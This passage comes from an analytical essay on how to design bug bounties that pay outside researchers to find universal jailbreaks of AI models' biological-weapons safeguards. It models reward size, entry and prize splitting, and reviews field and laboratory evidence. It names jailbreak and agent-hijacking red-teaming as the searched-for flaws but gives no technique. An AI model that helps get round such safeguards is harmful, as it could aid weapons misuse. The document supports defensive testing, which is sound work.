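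A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could plausibly cause far more than $94,000 of harm, so for the most serious flaws, too little searching seems more likely than too much. But the developer may not bear most of that harm, so it may have little reason of its own to offer a larger reward. For minor flaws, a generous reward could easily attract too many people.

### How large the reward should be

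*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models this kind of search, with bug bounties as one example. Each person has a private cost of searching and decides only whether to search, doing so if that cost is below some threshold. As in the earlier example, a searcher's chance of winning equals the chance that somebody finds the flaw, divided by the expected number of searchers.

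They derive the best reward for a very large pool. If W is the value of the flaw, q the chance that one searcher finds it and c the lowest cost in the pool, the developer should offer

W × c × ln(Wq/c) / (Wq − c).

With q = 0.2 and c = $4,000, this gives a best reward of about $30,500 for a flaw worth $50,000 and about $80,000 for one worth $1 million. The best reward rises much more slowly than the flaw's value because each extra searcher is less likely to find something the others would miss. A $50,000 reward for a $1 million flaw is therefore about $30,000 too low.

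Even an unlimited pool of potential searchers may miss the flaw, because people stop joining once the expected reward falls to the lowest cost of searching. With a $50,000 reward and a lowest cost of $4,000, about eleven people search on average, and they find the flaw 89% of the time. To reach 99%, the developer would have to offer about $93,000. Certainty is possible only if some people would search without a reward, perhaps because they enjoy it or want the reputation.

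In a small invited pool, a self-interested developer offers too little. A higher reward attracts people with higher costs, but the developer also pays more to those who would have searched anyway. Suppose the developer invites ten researchers, whose costs are spread evenly between zero and $20,000, to look for a flaw worth $50,000. A reward of about $21,000 is best for the developer and attracts 1.8 searchers on average. The best reward for the developer and researchers combined is about $38,000, which attracts 2.9 on average.

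### Inviting more people

Inviting more people can make discovery less likely, because each invitation discourages the others from searching. In one of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, nearly everyone's cost of searching is close to the value of the prize, and anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw. The chance that somebody finds it falls from 31.1% with two invitations to 29.2% with four, then starts to rise again.

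This is probably not a serious concern for universal jailbreaks. Gersbach and colleagues show that the fall can't happen if the flaw is hard enough to find. When each searcher has a 0.2 chance of finding the flaw, their condition rules out the fall unless costs are very tightly bunched. In the family of cost distributions they use, at least half the pool would need costs within about 8% of the maximum.

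A developer's own testers can do more to discourage outsiders from searching. Anthropic may reject a report as a duplicate because its staff already know about the flaw. Suppose searching costs $5,000 and the developer pays nothing if its staff find the flaw, which they do 30% of the time. Adding the staff cuts the number of outsiders who search from eight to four, and the chance that anybody finds the flaw from 83% to 71%. The developer's average reward payment also falls, from about $41,600 to $20,700, not counting the cost of the staff. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that a developer that hires an internal team must make sure the team is good enough, relative to the crowd, to make up for the outsiders it discourages.

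### One reward or two

A developer might also pay the second person to find the same flaw. If it splits the $50,000 into two rewards of $25,000, each of the five researchers expects $4,675 instead of $6,723, because two or more find the flaw only 26% of the time. Gersbach and colleagues prove that, for a given total of promised prizes, a single prize attracts the most searchers and gives the best chance of discovery.

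This is the opposite of Deng and colleagues' advice to an organiser that wants more entrants. Equal prizes help people who expect to finish behind stronger rivals, but here every finder is equally likely to be first. Azmat and Möller found a single prize more attractive for the same reason when results were pure luck. A second prize also often goes unclaimed. If some researchers are consistently slower than others, a second prize again helps attract them.

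Comparing promised totals makes sense for a contest with a fixed budget, but less so for a bounty. Two rewards of $25,000 cost the developer $23,376 on average, compared with $33,616 for one reward of $50,000. Raising the two rewards to about $36,000 each makes the average cost the same as with the single reward. It also makes each researcher's expected reward the same, because in this model that is always the average payout divided by the number of researchers. A developer that budgets for its average payout, rather than for a fixed total, therefore has no reason to prefer winner-takes-all to two rewards.

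Splitting the reward can look better for the developer if the promised total is too high. In another of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, scaled to dollars, two researchers are each sure to find a flaw worth $100,000 if they search, at costs of up to $50,000. A single reward of $50,000 gives the developer an average gain of $44,400. Splitting it into $37,500 and $12,500 raises the gain to $48,000, but a single reward of $33,300 would raise it to $50,000. The split helps only because it discourages some excess searching, and a smaller reward does this more directly.

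### Choosing how hard to search

So far each researcher has only chosen whether to search. If they also choose how hard to work, a first-finder bounty can become a Tullock contest, in which each researcher's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. This happens if the flaw certainly exists, there is no deadline and each researcher's chance of finding it on any day is proportional to that day's effort. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) credits Baye and Hoppe with first proving that a patent race is equivalent to a Tullock contest when firms are patient. The earlier results in favour of one prize therefore apply to this kind of bounty. With a deadline, it is possible that nobody wins, and the equivalence no longer holds.

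Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model of repeated attempts differs in another way, because the best result wins even if it is poor. They find that when entrants can make unlimited attempts, total spending on search equals the prize, however many people enter. With a $50,000 prize and a cost of $500 per attempt, five entrants make 20 attempts each on average and six make about 17, for an average total of 100 in both cases. Adding a sixth researcher therefore does not increase the total number of attempts, whereas in the first-finder model it raises the chance of discovery.

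The best result gets slightly worse as more people enter, because each entrant settles for a weaker result. With two entrants, the winning result is on average in the top 0.67% of possible results, and with five it is in the top 0.83%. Ozdenoren and Erkurt conclude that two entrants are best when search is unlimited.

A limit on attempts can reverse the discouraging effect of more rivals. Suppose each entrant can make only two attempts and keeps the better result. With one rival, an entrant stops after the first attempt if its result is in the top 10%. With four rivals, the entrant stops only if it is in the top 6%. More rivals therefore make a second attempt more likely, as long as attempts cost little relative to the prize. This gives an organiser that limits queries or testing time more reason to invite a larger group.

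Which model fits depends on what the developer pays for. If a bounty pays for a jailbreak that passes a fixed set of questions, improving the jailbreak after it passes earns the finder nothing more and may let somebody else report first, so the first-finder model fits better. A competition for the most severe finding by a closing date is closer to Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model.

When the best finding wins, the right number of prizes also depends on what researchers know before they enter. Gersbach and colleagues describe two earlier models with different answers. Ghosh and Kleinberg assume that people already know how good their submission will be, and find that a fixed number of equal prizes attracts the most entrants. Sarne and Lepioshkin assume that people learn this only after entering, and find that one prize attracts the most. A researcher who already has a promising technique is closer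 to the first case, and one starting from nothing is closer to the second. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) proves that even in the first case, a single prize always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible expected quality of the top submission.

### Flaws that may not exist

A researcher who looks for a universal jailbreak can't be sure that one exists. If the chance is one half, each of the five researchers expects $3,362 instead of $6,723. Entry falls by more than half. If each search costs $4,000, only three people take part instead of eleven, and they find the flaw less than half the time when it does exist.

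If five people have searched and found nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 50% to 25%. A sixth person who knows this expects only $2,468 from searching if no one else is. A developer that announces many hours of unsuccessful testing may therefore discourage the next researcher, even if it offers the same reward. Keeping the result secret would encourage more searching, but some of the searchers would have stayed away if they had known.

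*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that the developer plant a flaw and reward whoever finds it. The planted flaw is worth nothing to the developer, but it gives people another chance to earn money while they look for real ones. The paper finds that one planted flaw is enough, and that the incentive is strongest when every searcher is certain to find it.

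Suppose the developer moves half of its $50,000 to a planted flaw. Eight researchers search instead of three, and their chance of finding the real flaw, if it exists, rises from 49% to 83%. To attract eight people with a reward for the real flaw alone, the developer would have to promise about $77,000. The planted flaw attracts researchers because the developer is almost sure to pay for it, which also raises the developer's average spending from $12,200 to $35,400. Gersbach and colleagues find that planting is most useful when the budget is small, real flaws are likely to exist, or the developer places a high value on finding them.

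Planted flaws seem harder to use in AI safety. People in the model commit all their search effort at the start, so they have no reason to stop after finding the planted flaw. A real tester might collect the easy reward and leave. The developer would also have to plant a harmless flaw that takes the same kind of searching to find as a dangerous one, which may be difficult when it doesn't know what the dangerous one looks like.

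### Rewards that vary with severity

In the planted-flaw model, a search covers every flaw at once, so it doesn't matter which flaw carries the reward as long as enough people take part. Severity matters more when researchers choose what to look for. Suppose finding a severe flaw is worth $200,000 to the developer and each searcher has a 10% chance of finding it, while finding a minor one is worth $20,000 and each searcher has a 40% chance. If the rewards are equal, a lone researcher looks for the minor flaw. The reward for the severe flaw must be more than four times as large for the researcher to prefer looking for it.

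Making rewards proportional to value overcorrects. If the developer pays half of each flaw's value, $100,000 and $10,000, the first 22 researchers all look for the severe flaw, and only the 23rd does better looking for the minor one. The developer would get the most value from its searchers if the tenth switched. This is excess entry again, but now into one type of search at the expense of another. Rewards that rose somewhat less steeply with value would spread researchers better.

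A severity scale may be unnecessary if there is only one kind of work to do. Drugov and colleagues compare a single prize for the best entrant above a standard with payment rules that also depend on the quality of each result. When luck is light-tailed, none of those rules gets more effort than the single prize from the same budget. The main reason to pay by severity is therefore to influence what people look for.

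Researchers must also be able to predict their reward. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google publishes maximum rewards by type and severity, but its reviewers decide the final amount. They may add a bonus for a good report or reduce the reward for an attack that works only in limited conditions. A researcher who is indifferent to risk finds an uncertain reward as attractive as a certain one with the same average, but the published maximum overstates that average.

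### OpenAI's two prizes

OpenAI's two prizes in 2025 were for different achievements, not for first and second place. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten questions about biological and chemical risks, and $10,000 to the first team to clear all ten using several jailbreak prompts. OpenAI could also pay smaller amounts for partial success. It had used the same two-prize rule for an earlier bounty on ChatGPT's agent.

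The programme was closer to a contest than an open-ended bounty is. Apart from the discretionary awards, OpenAI could owe at most $35,000, and entrants raced each other for both prizes. But OpenAI might owe nothing, and the second universal jailbreak had no guaranteed reward. The $10,000 prize worked more like a bounty on an easier flaw. Results about second prizes in rank-order contests therefore don't apply directly.

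The smaller prize may have given people more reason to enter than the larger one. Suppose five teams each had a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and a 30% chance of passing with several prompts. Each team could expect an average of $1,131 from the $25,000 prize and $1,664 from the $10,000 prize. Offering all $35,000 for a universal jailbreak would have reduced each team's expected total from $2,795 to $1,584. But the easier prize might also have led some teams to stop looking for a universal method, which is presumably what OpenAI most wanted to know about.

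OpenAI dropped the smaller prize in its next round. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, still offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, but on five questions instead of ten. In the example, a team's chance of success would have to triple, from 5% to about 15%, to make up for the lost prize. Having fewer questions may raise that chance, but how much depends on the questions and the safeguards.

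The standing programme that replaced it in July 2026 may no longer pay only the first finder. In its announcement, OpenAI offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak", but doesn't use the word "first" or give a rule for duplicates. Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) reports that separate workarounds for individual questions do not count as universal, but doesn't mention what happens when two people succeed. OpenAI may pay every finder, or every finder with a different method, or it may have left the first-finder rule to the terms that participants receive.

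Five applicants who each have a 0.2 chance of success would expect $10,000 apiece if OpenAI paid every finder, compared with $6,723 if it paid only the first. Paying every finder would raise OpenAI's average cost from $33,616 to $50,000, and each new participant would add another $10,000.

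## What field data show about rewards and entry

The models above explain why a larger reward should attract more or better entrants, but not how many more. Economists measure this with the *reward elasticity*, the percentage change in the number of reports when rewards rise by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.2, doubling the rewards brings in roughly 20% more reports. Nearly all the evidence comes from software security and online contests, because AI safety bounties are new and rare.

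### Google's reward increase

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main vulnerability programme, which it had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for the top tier, where a flaw could have global impact, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the bottom tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues used the increase to estimate how researchers respond to higher rewards. All six work at or with Google, and the data are Google's own, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

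The study covers 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 outside researchers reported to Google between January 2023 and December 2024. It compares the months before Google raised its rewards with the six months from July 2024. It excludes vulnerabilities found through grants or at special events, which Google often aims at its best researchers. Two smaller Google programmes, for product abuse and open-source software, did not change their rewards and served as a comparison.

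| Vulnerabilities | Per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the main programme | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier | 0.33 → 3.33 | $7,417 → $16,626 | 7.2 (2.2 to 32) |
| Exceptional reports | 1.50 → 5.66 | $5,064 → $11,567 | 2.2 (0.7 to 9.0) |
| Comparison programmes | 14.9 → 16.5 | $1,783 → $3,142 | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

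The main programme received 13 more vulnerabilities a month after the increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 22. Wang and colleagues also fitted one straight line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them. The jump was again 13, but the interval runs from −3 to 29 because there were so few later months, so there may have been no jump. A vulnerability can take months to find, so a sudden change in effort could show up only gradually in the monthly counts.

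The elasticity of 0.21 is less certain than its interval suggests. Numbers in the comparison programmes rose by 11% although their price lists stayed the same. If the main programme would have grown by as much anyway, its elasticity falls to about 0.15. The average payment in the comparison programmes also rose, by 76%, so average payments evidently depend on what people find as well as on what Google offers.

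On these averages, Google's payments in the main programme rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 a month. If Google had wanted only to find more vulnerabilities, each extra one would have cost about $11,500, more than seven times the old average.

But Google mainly wanted better reports, and the increase in those was much larger. Researchers found six top-tier vulnerabilities in the 18 months before the reward increase and 20 in the six months after. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional nearly quadrupled. These numbers are small, and Google changed the product categories in its price list at the same time, so some of the top-tier increase may come from reclassification. The result also depends on which reports count as valuable, since the elasticity for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity was only 0.26.

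In October 2024 Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products, which brought additional publicity. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud vulnerabilities from the analysis, which had made up about 40% of the main programme's earlier total, the increase in overall numbers disappeared, but the increases in top-tier vulnerabilities and exceptional reports remained. The evidence that larger rewards brought Google better reports is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they brought more reports.

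### Veterans and newcomers

Veterans, who had reported to the programme before the increase, found fewer vulnerabilities in total afterwards, which is normal because in any six months some people leave and others run out of ideas. But they found more top-tier vulnerabilities and wrote more exceptional reports. Across all researchers, the share of vulnerabilities in ordinary Google products fell by half. Veterans seem to have shifted their attention to the most valuable targets.

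The number of newcomers hardly rose, and most of them never found a genuine vulnerability. The extra output came from a small group of highly productive new researchers. This resembles Deng and colleagues' model, in which a larger prize adds few entrants but attracts the strongest. The model doesn't strictly apply, though, because Google pays for any number of findings and does not rank the people who report them.

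Google's competitors would want to know whether those productive newcomers had stopped working on another company's programme or had been doing something unrelated to security, but one company's data can't show this. Wang and colleagues could check only for movement between Google's own programmes. A handful of people switched, no more after the increase than before. The researchers know of no major competitor that changed its rewards during the study, so Google's relative pay rose, but they have no figures on the reports competitors received.

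The total kept growing into 2025, but top-tier vulnerabilities and exceptional reports tapered off later that year. Researchers may already have found most of those within reach. If so, a reward increase produces a one-time rise in such findings, not a steady supply. By then, reward increases at other companies and AI tools for finding bugs had made the cause hard to identify.

Doubling a reward would bring an AI developer a fifth more findings at an elasticity of 0.2 and more than three times as many at 2.2. A universal jailbreak seems closer to the flaws in Google's top tier, since few people can find one. But an invitation-only programme may miss the productive newcomers who accounted for much of Google's gain.

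### New programmes and existing ones

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) is an early test of competition between programmes. It uses the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid by February 2016, a little over two years after the platform opened. The paper's fitted curves show a researcher's expected payoff falling by 65% between the first and the tenth vulnerability within one programme, but rising by 55% across all programmes taken together. Researchers therefore had good reason to move between programmes.

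Maillart and colleagues then tested three hypotheses about new programmes, using the number of reports each existing programme received per month. Their 1,212 monthly observations are more than 35 programmes could have produced in that time, so this sample presumably included more programmes. They first predicted that existing programmes would receive fewer reports when more new ones opened, and all four versions of their regression supported this. In the simplest version, each launch was associated with 1.2 fewer reports a month for each existing programme.

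They also expected a larger loss when the new programmes paid more. The evidence for this was weak, as the effect was statistically significant in only one version, and only at the 10% level. Their last hypothesis, that older programmes would suffer most, failed. In the version with the most controls, a launch reduced a brand-new programme's reports by 1.2 a month, and this loss shrank with the programme's age, reaching zero at about 16 months. Perhaps the people inclined to leave an older programme had already left.

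Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, object that cause and effect may be reversed, with companies launching programmes because they see existing ones receiving many reports. The objection is fair, but if launches tend to happen when reports are plentiful, a simple regression will understate the damage new programmes do to existing ones.

Sridhar and Ng repeated the test on HackerOne's own records from 2014 to 2020, which cover more than 50,000 valid reports and include private programmes. They needed launches unrelated to how many reports other programmes were receiving, so they predicted launches from the number of data breaches publicly reported in the preceding nine months. They reasoned that news of breaches pushes company boards to start a bounty. With this correction, the effect of new programmes was no longer statistically significant.

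However, the correction raised the estimated loss to an existing programme from 0.04 reports a month per launch to 0.07 or 0.15, depending on the controls, and made the estimate far less certain. On the larger figure, ten launches would reduce a programme's reports by 1.5 a month, when the median programme receives only four. The 95% interval for the effect of ten launches runs from a loss of 4.6 reports to a gain of 1.7. An earlier version of the work, Stanford's *Hacking for Good*, had reported that new programmes do reduce reports to existing ones. Ng works for HackerOne, which profits from new programmes, so the reversal deserves some caution.

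Both versions put the reward elasticity at 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme, close to Google's figure for all vulnerabilities. Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low because they had no data on severity. HackerOne's programme managers suggested to them that beginners barely respond to money, while the best researchers respond more because they have more options, which fits what happened at Google.

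These studies average over companies with very different products. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes ask for nearly the same work from people with nearly the same experience, so one could draw far more participants from the other than a new programme typically draws from an older one.

### A surge of researchers

In spring 2020 the number of researchers rose much faster than the number of programmes, as some people left without work by the pandemic turned to bounties. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, studied this surge at Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main competitor, whose records include duplicates as well as paid reports. Valid reports rose greatly, but most of the increase was duplicates. The share of valid reports that earned money fell from about 36% in 2019 to 16% in 2020, then recovered in 2021. In an article for CEPR, a network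 of economists, the team calculates that the fall in this share alone cut the average payment per valid report by 55%.

The first-finder model predicts a pattern like this. If each researcher has a 0.2 chance of finding a flaw, increasing the number of researchers from 11 to 30 reduces the paid share of valid reports from 42% to 17%. The chance that somebody finds the flaw rises only from 91% to 99.9%.

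Zrahia and colleagues estimate that paid reports would have more than doubled if companies had launched enough programmes to keep paying the usual share of reports. This assumes that the additional programmes would have had as many undiscovered vulnerabilities as the existing ones, which is uncertain. But the surge shows that the pool of researchers can grow quickly when other work becomes scarce. An AI developer with a single jailbreak challenge could have offered them only one target.

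Researchers have since been moving into AI. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, the proportion of surveyed researchers who focus on AI rose from 9% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. Valid AI reports rose by 210% over the year to June 2025, with safety reports making up about a third of the increase and security reports the rest. The number of programmes that covered AI or received a valid AI report rose by 270%, so the average programme received about 16% fewer reports. Total rewards for these reports rose by 339%, or 42% per report. Because pay and the number of programmes rose together, these figures can't show how much of the growth came from higher pay.

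### Evidence from online contests

Contest platforms offer a more direct test of the theory, since the organiser usually pays for the best entry instead of the first valid one. On Taskcn, a Chinese website, people post tasks such as designing a logo and reward the submission they like best. DiPalantino and Vojnovic compared its records with their prediction that participation rises with the logarithm of the reward. The prediction fitted more experienced users better. Experienced people can presumably judge their chances better, so the theory may suit specialist testers better than the general public. But tasks with larger rewards may differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

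*Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* avoids this problem with a randomised experiment on the same site. The experimenters varied the size of the reward and, for some tasks, arranged for a good submission to appear early. Higher rewards attracted significantly more submissions, and better ones. But strong users were significantly less likely to enter a task that already had a good submission, and later entries were worse. A developer that publishes a leaderboard during a contest might therefore deter strong participants.

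Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 programming contests run by TopCoder. Their working paper, *The Effects of Increasing Competition and Uncertainty on Incentives and Extreme-Value Outcomes*, reports that more rivals reduced effort among competitors of every skill level but raised the chance that at least one would find an exceptional solution. When it was fairly clear how to solve the problem, the loss of effort mattered more. How to find a universal jailbreak is highly uncertain, so a search for one should benefit more than most contests from having more entrants.

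A second study of TopCoder had partly different results. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti examined 2,775 people whom TopCoder had randomly assigned to 755 contests. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

Moldovanu and Sela's model predicts this split. In the earlier example with one prize and three entrants, an entrant of skill s exerts effort of (2/3)s³. With a fourth entrant, this becomes (3/4)s⁴. The median entrant cuts their effort from 0.083 to 0.047 because they are now less likely to win, while the ablest raises theirs from 0.667 to 0.75 to stay ahead. Only entrants with skill above 8/9 increase their effort.

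Random assignment makes the second study more convincing evidence of how people react to rivals. But because participants couldn't choose between contests, the result doesn't show whether strong competitors would have avoided a crowded one.

### OpenAI's payout record

There is little public data on AI safety bounties. A few days after OpenAI announced its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it had rewarded two reports, with an average payment of $500, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, whose author is critical of the programme, reports that OpenAI had rewarded six reports by June and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum reward. If the first two payments averaged $500 and the other four $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in all.

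The essay dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. The programme may have run privately until then. Six rewards is a slow start if it had been running for about three months, but a very poor result if it had been running for nearly a year.

OpenAI's security bounty produced results much sooner. One day after the launch, Fortune (2023) reported 14 vulnerabilities and an average payment of $1,287.50. But the bounty covered ordinary software faults, which thousands of people already knew how to look for.

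The essay offers three explanations for the low total.

- OpenAI's agents may already be fairly robust. The essay's author thinks this the most likely explanation.
- Too few people may know about the programme or try it. According to Longpre and colleagues, AI vendors' disclosure policies vary substantially in accessibility, so some may be hard to find.
- OpenAI may define valid reports narrowly to save money. It doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell.

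The rules and rewards may explain it without any bad faith. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and a hijacking attack must work at least half the time. Suppose a search takes 40 hours, and the researcher could earn $50 an hour elsewhere. Even if every success earned the maximum of $7,500, the researcher would need a 27% chance of success to break even. At the $250 that OpenAI has typically paid, the researcher would lose money even if success were certain. That leaves people who enjoy the work, want the reputation or stumble on a flaw while using the product.

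OpenAI could narrow down the explanations by publishing how many reports it received, how many were duplicates and why it rejected the rest. Few reports would suggest that people don't know about the programme or don't find it worthwhile. Many rejections under the reproducibility rule would suggest the rule is too strict. The evidence that the systems are robust would be much stronger if many capable people had searched hard and found little, but OpenAI would need to know how long they had spent.

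The security bounty also shows how easily payout totals can mislead. When OpenAI raised its maximum security reward fivefold in March 2025, it had rewarded 209 reports in nearly two years, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The monthly rate of rewarded reports rose by nearly 90% after a 400% increase in the maximum, an elasticity of about 0.2, close to Google's. But the average payment in early 2026 was $590.95, less than half the figure at launch, so most researchers did not benefit from the higher maximum. OpenAI also released many new products that year, which gave people more to search.

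### How to measure what rivals lose

No study appears to have examined how researchers choose between AI developers, and Wang and colleagues knew of none that measured how readily researchers switch between bounty programmes of any kind. The nearest work on AI, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), examines what AI vendors publish about bounties and disclosure, and identifies nine with clear procedures for handling AI vulnerabilities. Clear procedures may affect where researchers choose to work, but a survey of published policies can't show whether they do.

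The reward increases of 2026 could fill this gap in the evidence if developers shared their records. A study could compare the hours each researcher spent on OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology challenges before and after 9 July, when OpenAI doubled its reward. Suppose researchers spent 300 more hours a month on OpenAI's challenge and 120 fewer on Anthropic's. Then 40% of OpenAI's gain would have come from Anthropic's challenge, and the extra reward would have added only 180 hours of searching a month overall. Hours or logged attempts would be much more useful measures than successful reports, because universal jailbreaks are so rare that a change in their number could easily be due to chance.

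The study would also have to identify which researchers switched contests. In Deng and colleagues' model, with a pool of 11 and a single winner in each contest, OpenAI's increase from $25,000 to $50,000 raises its share of entrants only from 49% to 51%. But the strongest 3% or so of the pool, who had all preferred Anthropic's $35,000, now all prefer OpenAI. Comparing total numbers would miss this shift almost entirely. Scores from earlier testing rounds could serve as a rough measure of skill if the researchers earned them before the rewards changed.

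The effect of OpenAI's reward is hard to isolate because OpenAI changed other terms of its programme on the same day. Anthropic had also recently opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks, which could have drawn its testers away from biology whatever OpenAI paid. Comparing Anthropic's testers who already had access to OpenAI's programme with those who didn't would partly solve this problem. Anthropic's own changes should affect both groups, so a larger fall in hours among the first group would be evidence that OpenAI's reward contributed. The groups may still differ, since people who work for both companies are probably more skilled and more responsive to money.

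The data are split among several organisations. OpenAI runs its public bounties on Bugcrowd, Anthropic uses HackerOne, and the biology programmes require non-disclosure agreements. To combine the data, the companies would have to let an independent researcher match participants across programmes without revealing their names or methods.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. The two developers could agree to keep all other rules fixed for a year while one of them offered a reward of either $50,000 or $35,000, chosen at random at the start of each month. If researchers spent fewer hours on the other company's bounty in the $50,000 months, the higher reward would be the likely cause. Some researchers might hold back a finding until a $50,000 month, so the developer would need to fix each researcher's reward when they began searching, not when they reported.

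## Entrants who do not maximise expected prize money

Field data can't show whether an entrant chose well, because outsiders don't know the entrant's search costs or alternatives. In a laboratory, experimenters set the prizes and the cost of effort, so they can calculate the best choice and compare it with what participants do. Participants usually work harder than theory predicts and sort themselves between contests less neatly.

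### Effort above the prediction

Most of these experiments use money to represent effort. People receive a sum at the start of each round, spend as much of it as they like on trying to win a prize, and keep the rest. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) covers three kinds of contest: Tullock contests, all-pay auctions (in which the highest spender always wins) and Lazear-Rosen tournaments (in which luck is added to effort). Overspending is common in Tullock contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but average effort in tournaments is usually close to the prediction.

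*Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2010) lists 26 results from 12 earlier studies of the simplest Tullock contest. Spending ranges from 68% to 356% of the equilibrium level, with a median of about 180%. Ten of the results come from one study in which people played only once and had no chance to learn. Without those ten, the median is about 137%.

Suppose three equally able entrants compete for $50,000. In equilibrium, each does $11,111 worth of work and expects to gain $5,556. If they all work 37% harder, each still expects to gain about $1,400. If they all work 80% harder, the organiser gets $60,000 worth of work for $50,000, and each entrant loses $3,333 on average. An organiser might welcome that for one round, but it would be unwise to count on the same people entering again.

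In two of the 12 studies, people spent about 30% less than predicted. In both, the prize was larger than people's budgets, so in equilibrium they would risk about two-thirds of their money, compared with a third or less in the studies that found overspending. The studies differ in many other ways, and Morgan and colleagues warn against attributing the contrast to one cause. But a researcher who has to give up most of their free time for two months seems more like the people who underspent.

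The advice to offer a single prize would still hold if people overspent by the same proportion under every prize structure, because it depends only on how the structures compare. *The Creativity Contest* reports an experiment in which people competed by proposing ideas. Dividing a fixed sum into more prizes reduced average effort, as predicted, and made the ideas less novel. Having more prizes also increased the number of ideas per person without making them less useful, which might suit a developer that wants many different findings.

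### Choosing whether to enter

Morgan and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 102 students at the University of Nottingham, who played 50 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, everyone received 100 points and had 15 seconds to choose between a guaranteed 10 extra points and entering a Tullock contest. The prize was 50 points for some groups and 200 for others. The screen showed how many people had entered so far and, after each round, how much each choice had earned.

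With n equal entrants, each can expect to gain the prize divided by n². A 50-point prize is therefore worth 12.5 points to each of two entrants but only 5.6 to each of three, so two people should enter. By the same reasoning, four should enter for a 200-point prize.

In the last 25 rounds, an average of 2.5 people entered the small contest and 3.7 entered the large one. Quadrupling the prize was predicted to double entry but raised it by only about half. Effort moved closer to the prediction with practice. When two people entered the small contest, they spent 172% more than predicted in the first ten rounds and 41% more in the last ten. When four entered the large contest, the excess fell from 19% to 3%.

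Entrants to the small contest earned about 5% less than people who took the certain payment, and entrants to the large contest earned about 10% more. These percentages include the 100 points that everyone received. Without them, the small contest paid about half the certain payment of 10 points, and the large contest paid about double it. In theory, free entry should make the contest worth about as much as the certain payment, since people would join if it were worth more and leave if it were worth less. In the large-prize groups, the two choices paid about the same at first, but their payoffs later diverged. Entry hardly changed between the first and second halves of the experiment, even though people could see after every round what both choices had earned.

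One way to explain this is that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not always. Morgan and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, called a quantal response equilibrium, to the entry numbers. It fits well but requires a lot of error. At their estimate, someone offered either 100 or 110 points would take the 100 about a third of the time, which they rightly find hard to believe. (The paper gives the third as the share who would take the 110, but its formula implies the reverse.)

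*Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry* reports a similar experiment that varied the payment for staying out. As predicted, fewer people entered when this payment was higher. When it was low, total effort did not depend on whether entrants were told how many rivals they had, which agrees with Deng and colleagues' result about announcing the number of entrants.

### Choosing between contests

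Safety researchers may have to choose between two contests, as well as between a contest and other work. Buyukboyaci (2016), in *A Designer's Choice Between Single-Prize and Parallel Tournaments*, tested the choice between contests with students at the California Institute of Technology. Of 88 participants, 44 played in pairs and chose between a contest with a larger prize and one with a smaller prize. In each round, participants were randomly assigned high or low ability. After learning whether their opponent had chosen the same contest, they picked high or low effort. Each unit of effort cost a high-ability participant 0.4 points and a low-ability participant either 0.5 or 1. The table gives the equilibrium prediction in brackets.

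| Prizes in points | Cost of effort to the less able | Able people choosing the larger prize | Less able people choosing it | Able share of those choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 18 | 1.0 | 76% (100%) | 32% (0%) | 70% (100%) |
| 25 and 18 | 0.5 | 70% (100%) | 50% (0%) | 58% (100%) |
| 42 and 18 | 1.0 | 87% (100%) | 47% (50%) | 65% (67%) |
| 42 and 18 | 0.5 | 87% (100%) | 80% (61%) | 52% (62%) |

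As predicted, able people were always more likely than less able people to choose the larger prize. But when the prizes were close in value, a quarter or more of the able people avoided the larger one, and many less able people chose it instead. Raising the larger prize from 25 to 42 points attracted additional able entrants but a greater number of less able ones, which lowered the average ability of the field, as the equilibrium also predicts.

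Sorting errors did not change which design was better for the organiser. When the two kinds of people differed greatly in ability, two contests earned the organiser 3.5 points per person after paying the prizes, while a single contest lost 1.0. When they were similar, the single contest earned 15.3 and the two contests 4.9. Theory predicted both rankings. The first result is consistent with the earlier advice to keep a budget in one contest, because that advice assumed a fixed budget. Here, the organiser needed a prize of 70 points in a single contest to get the less able to work hard, while the prizes in the two contests totalled 43 points.

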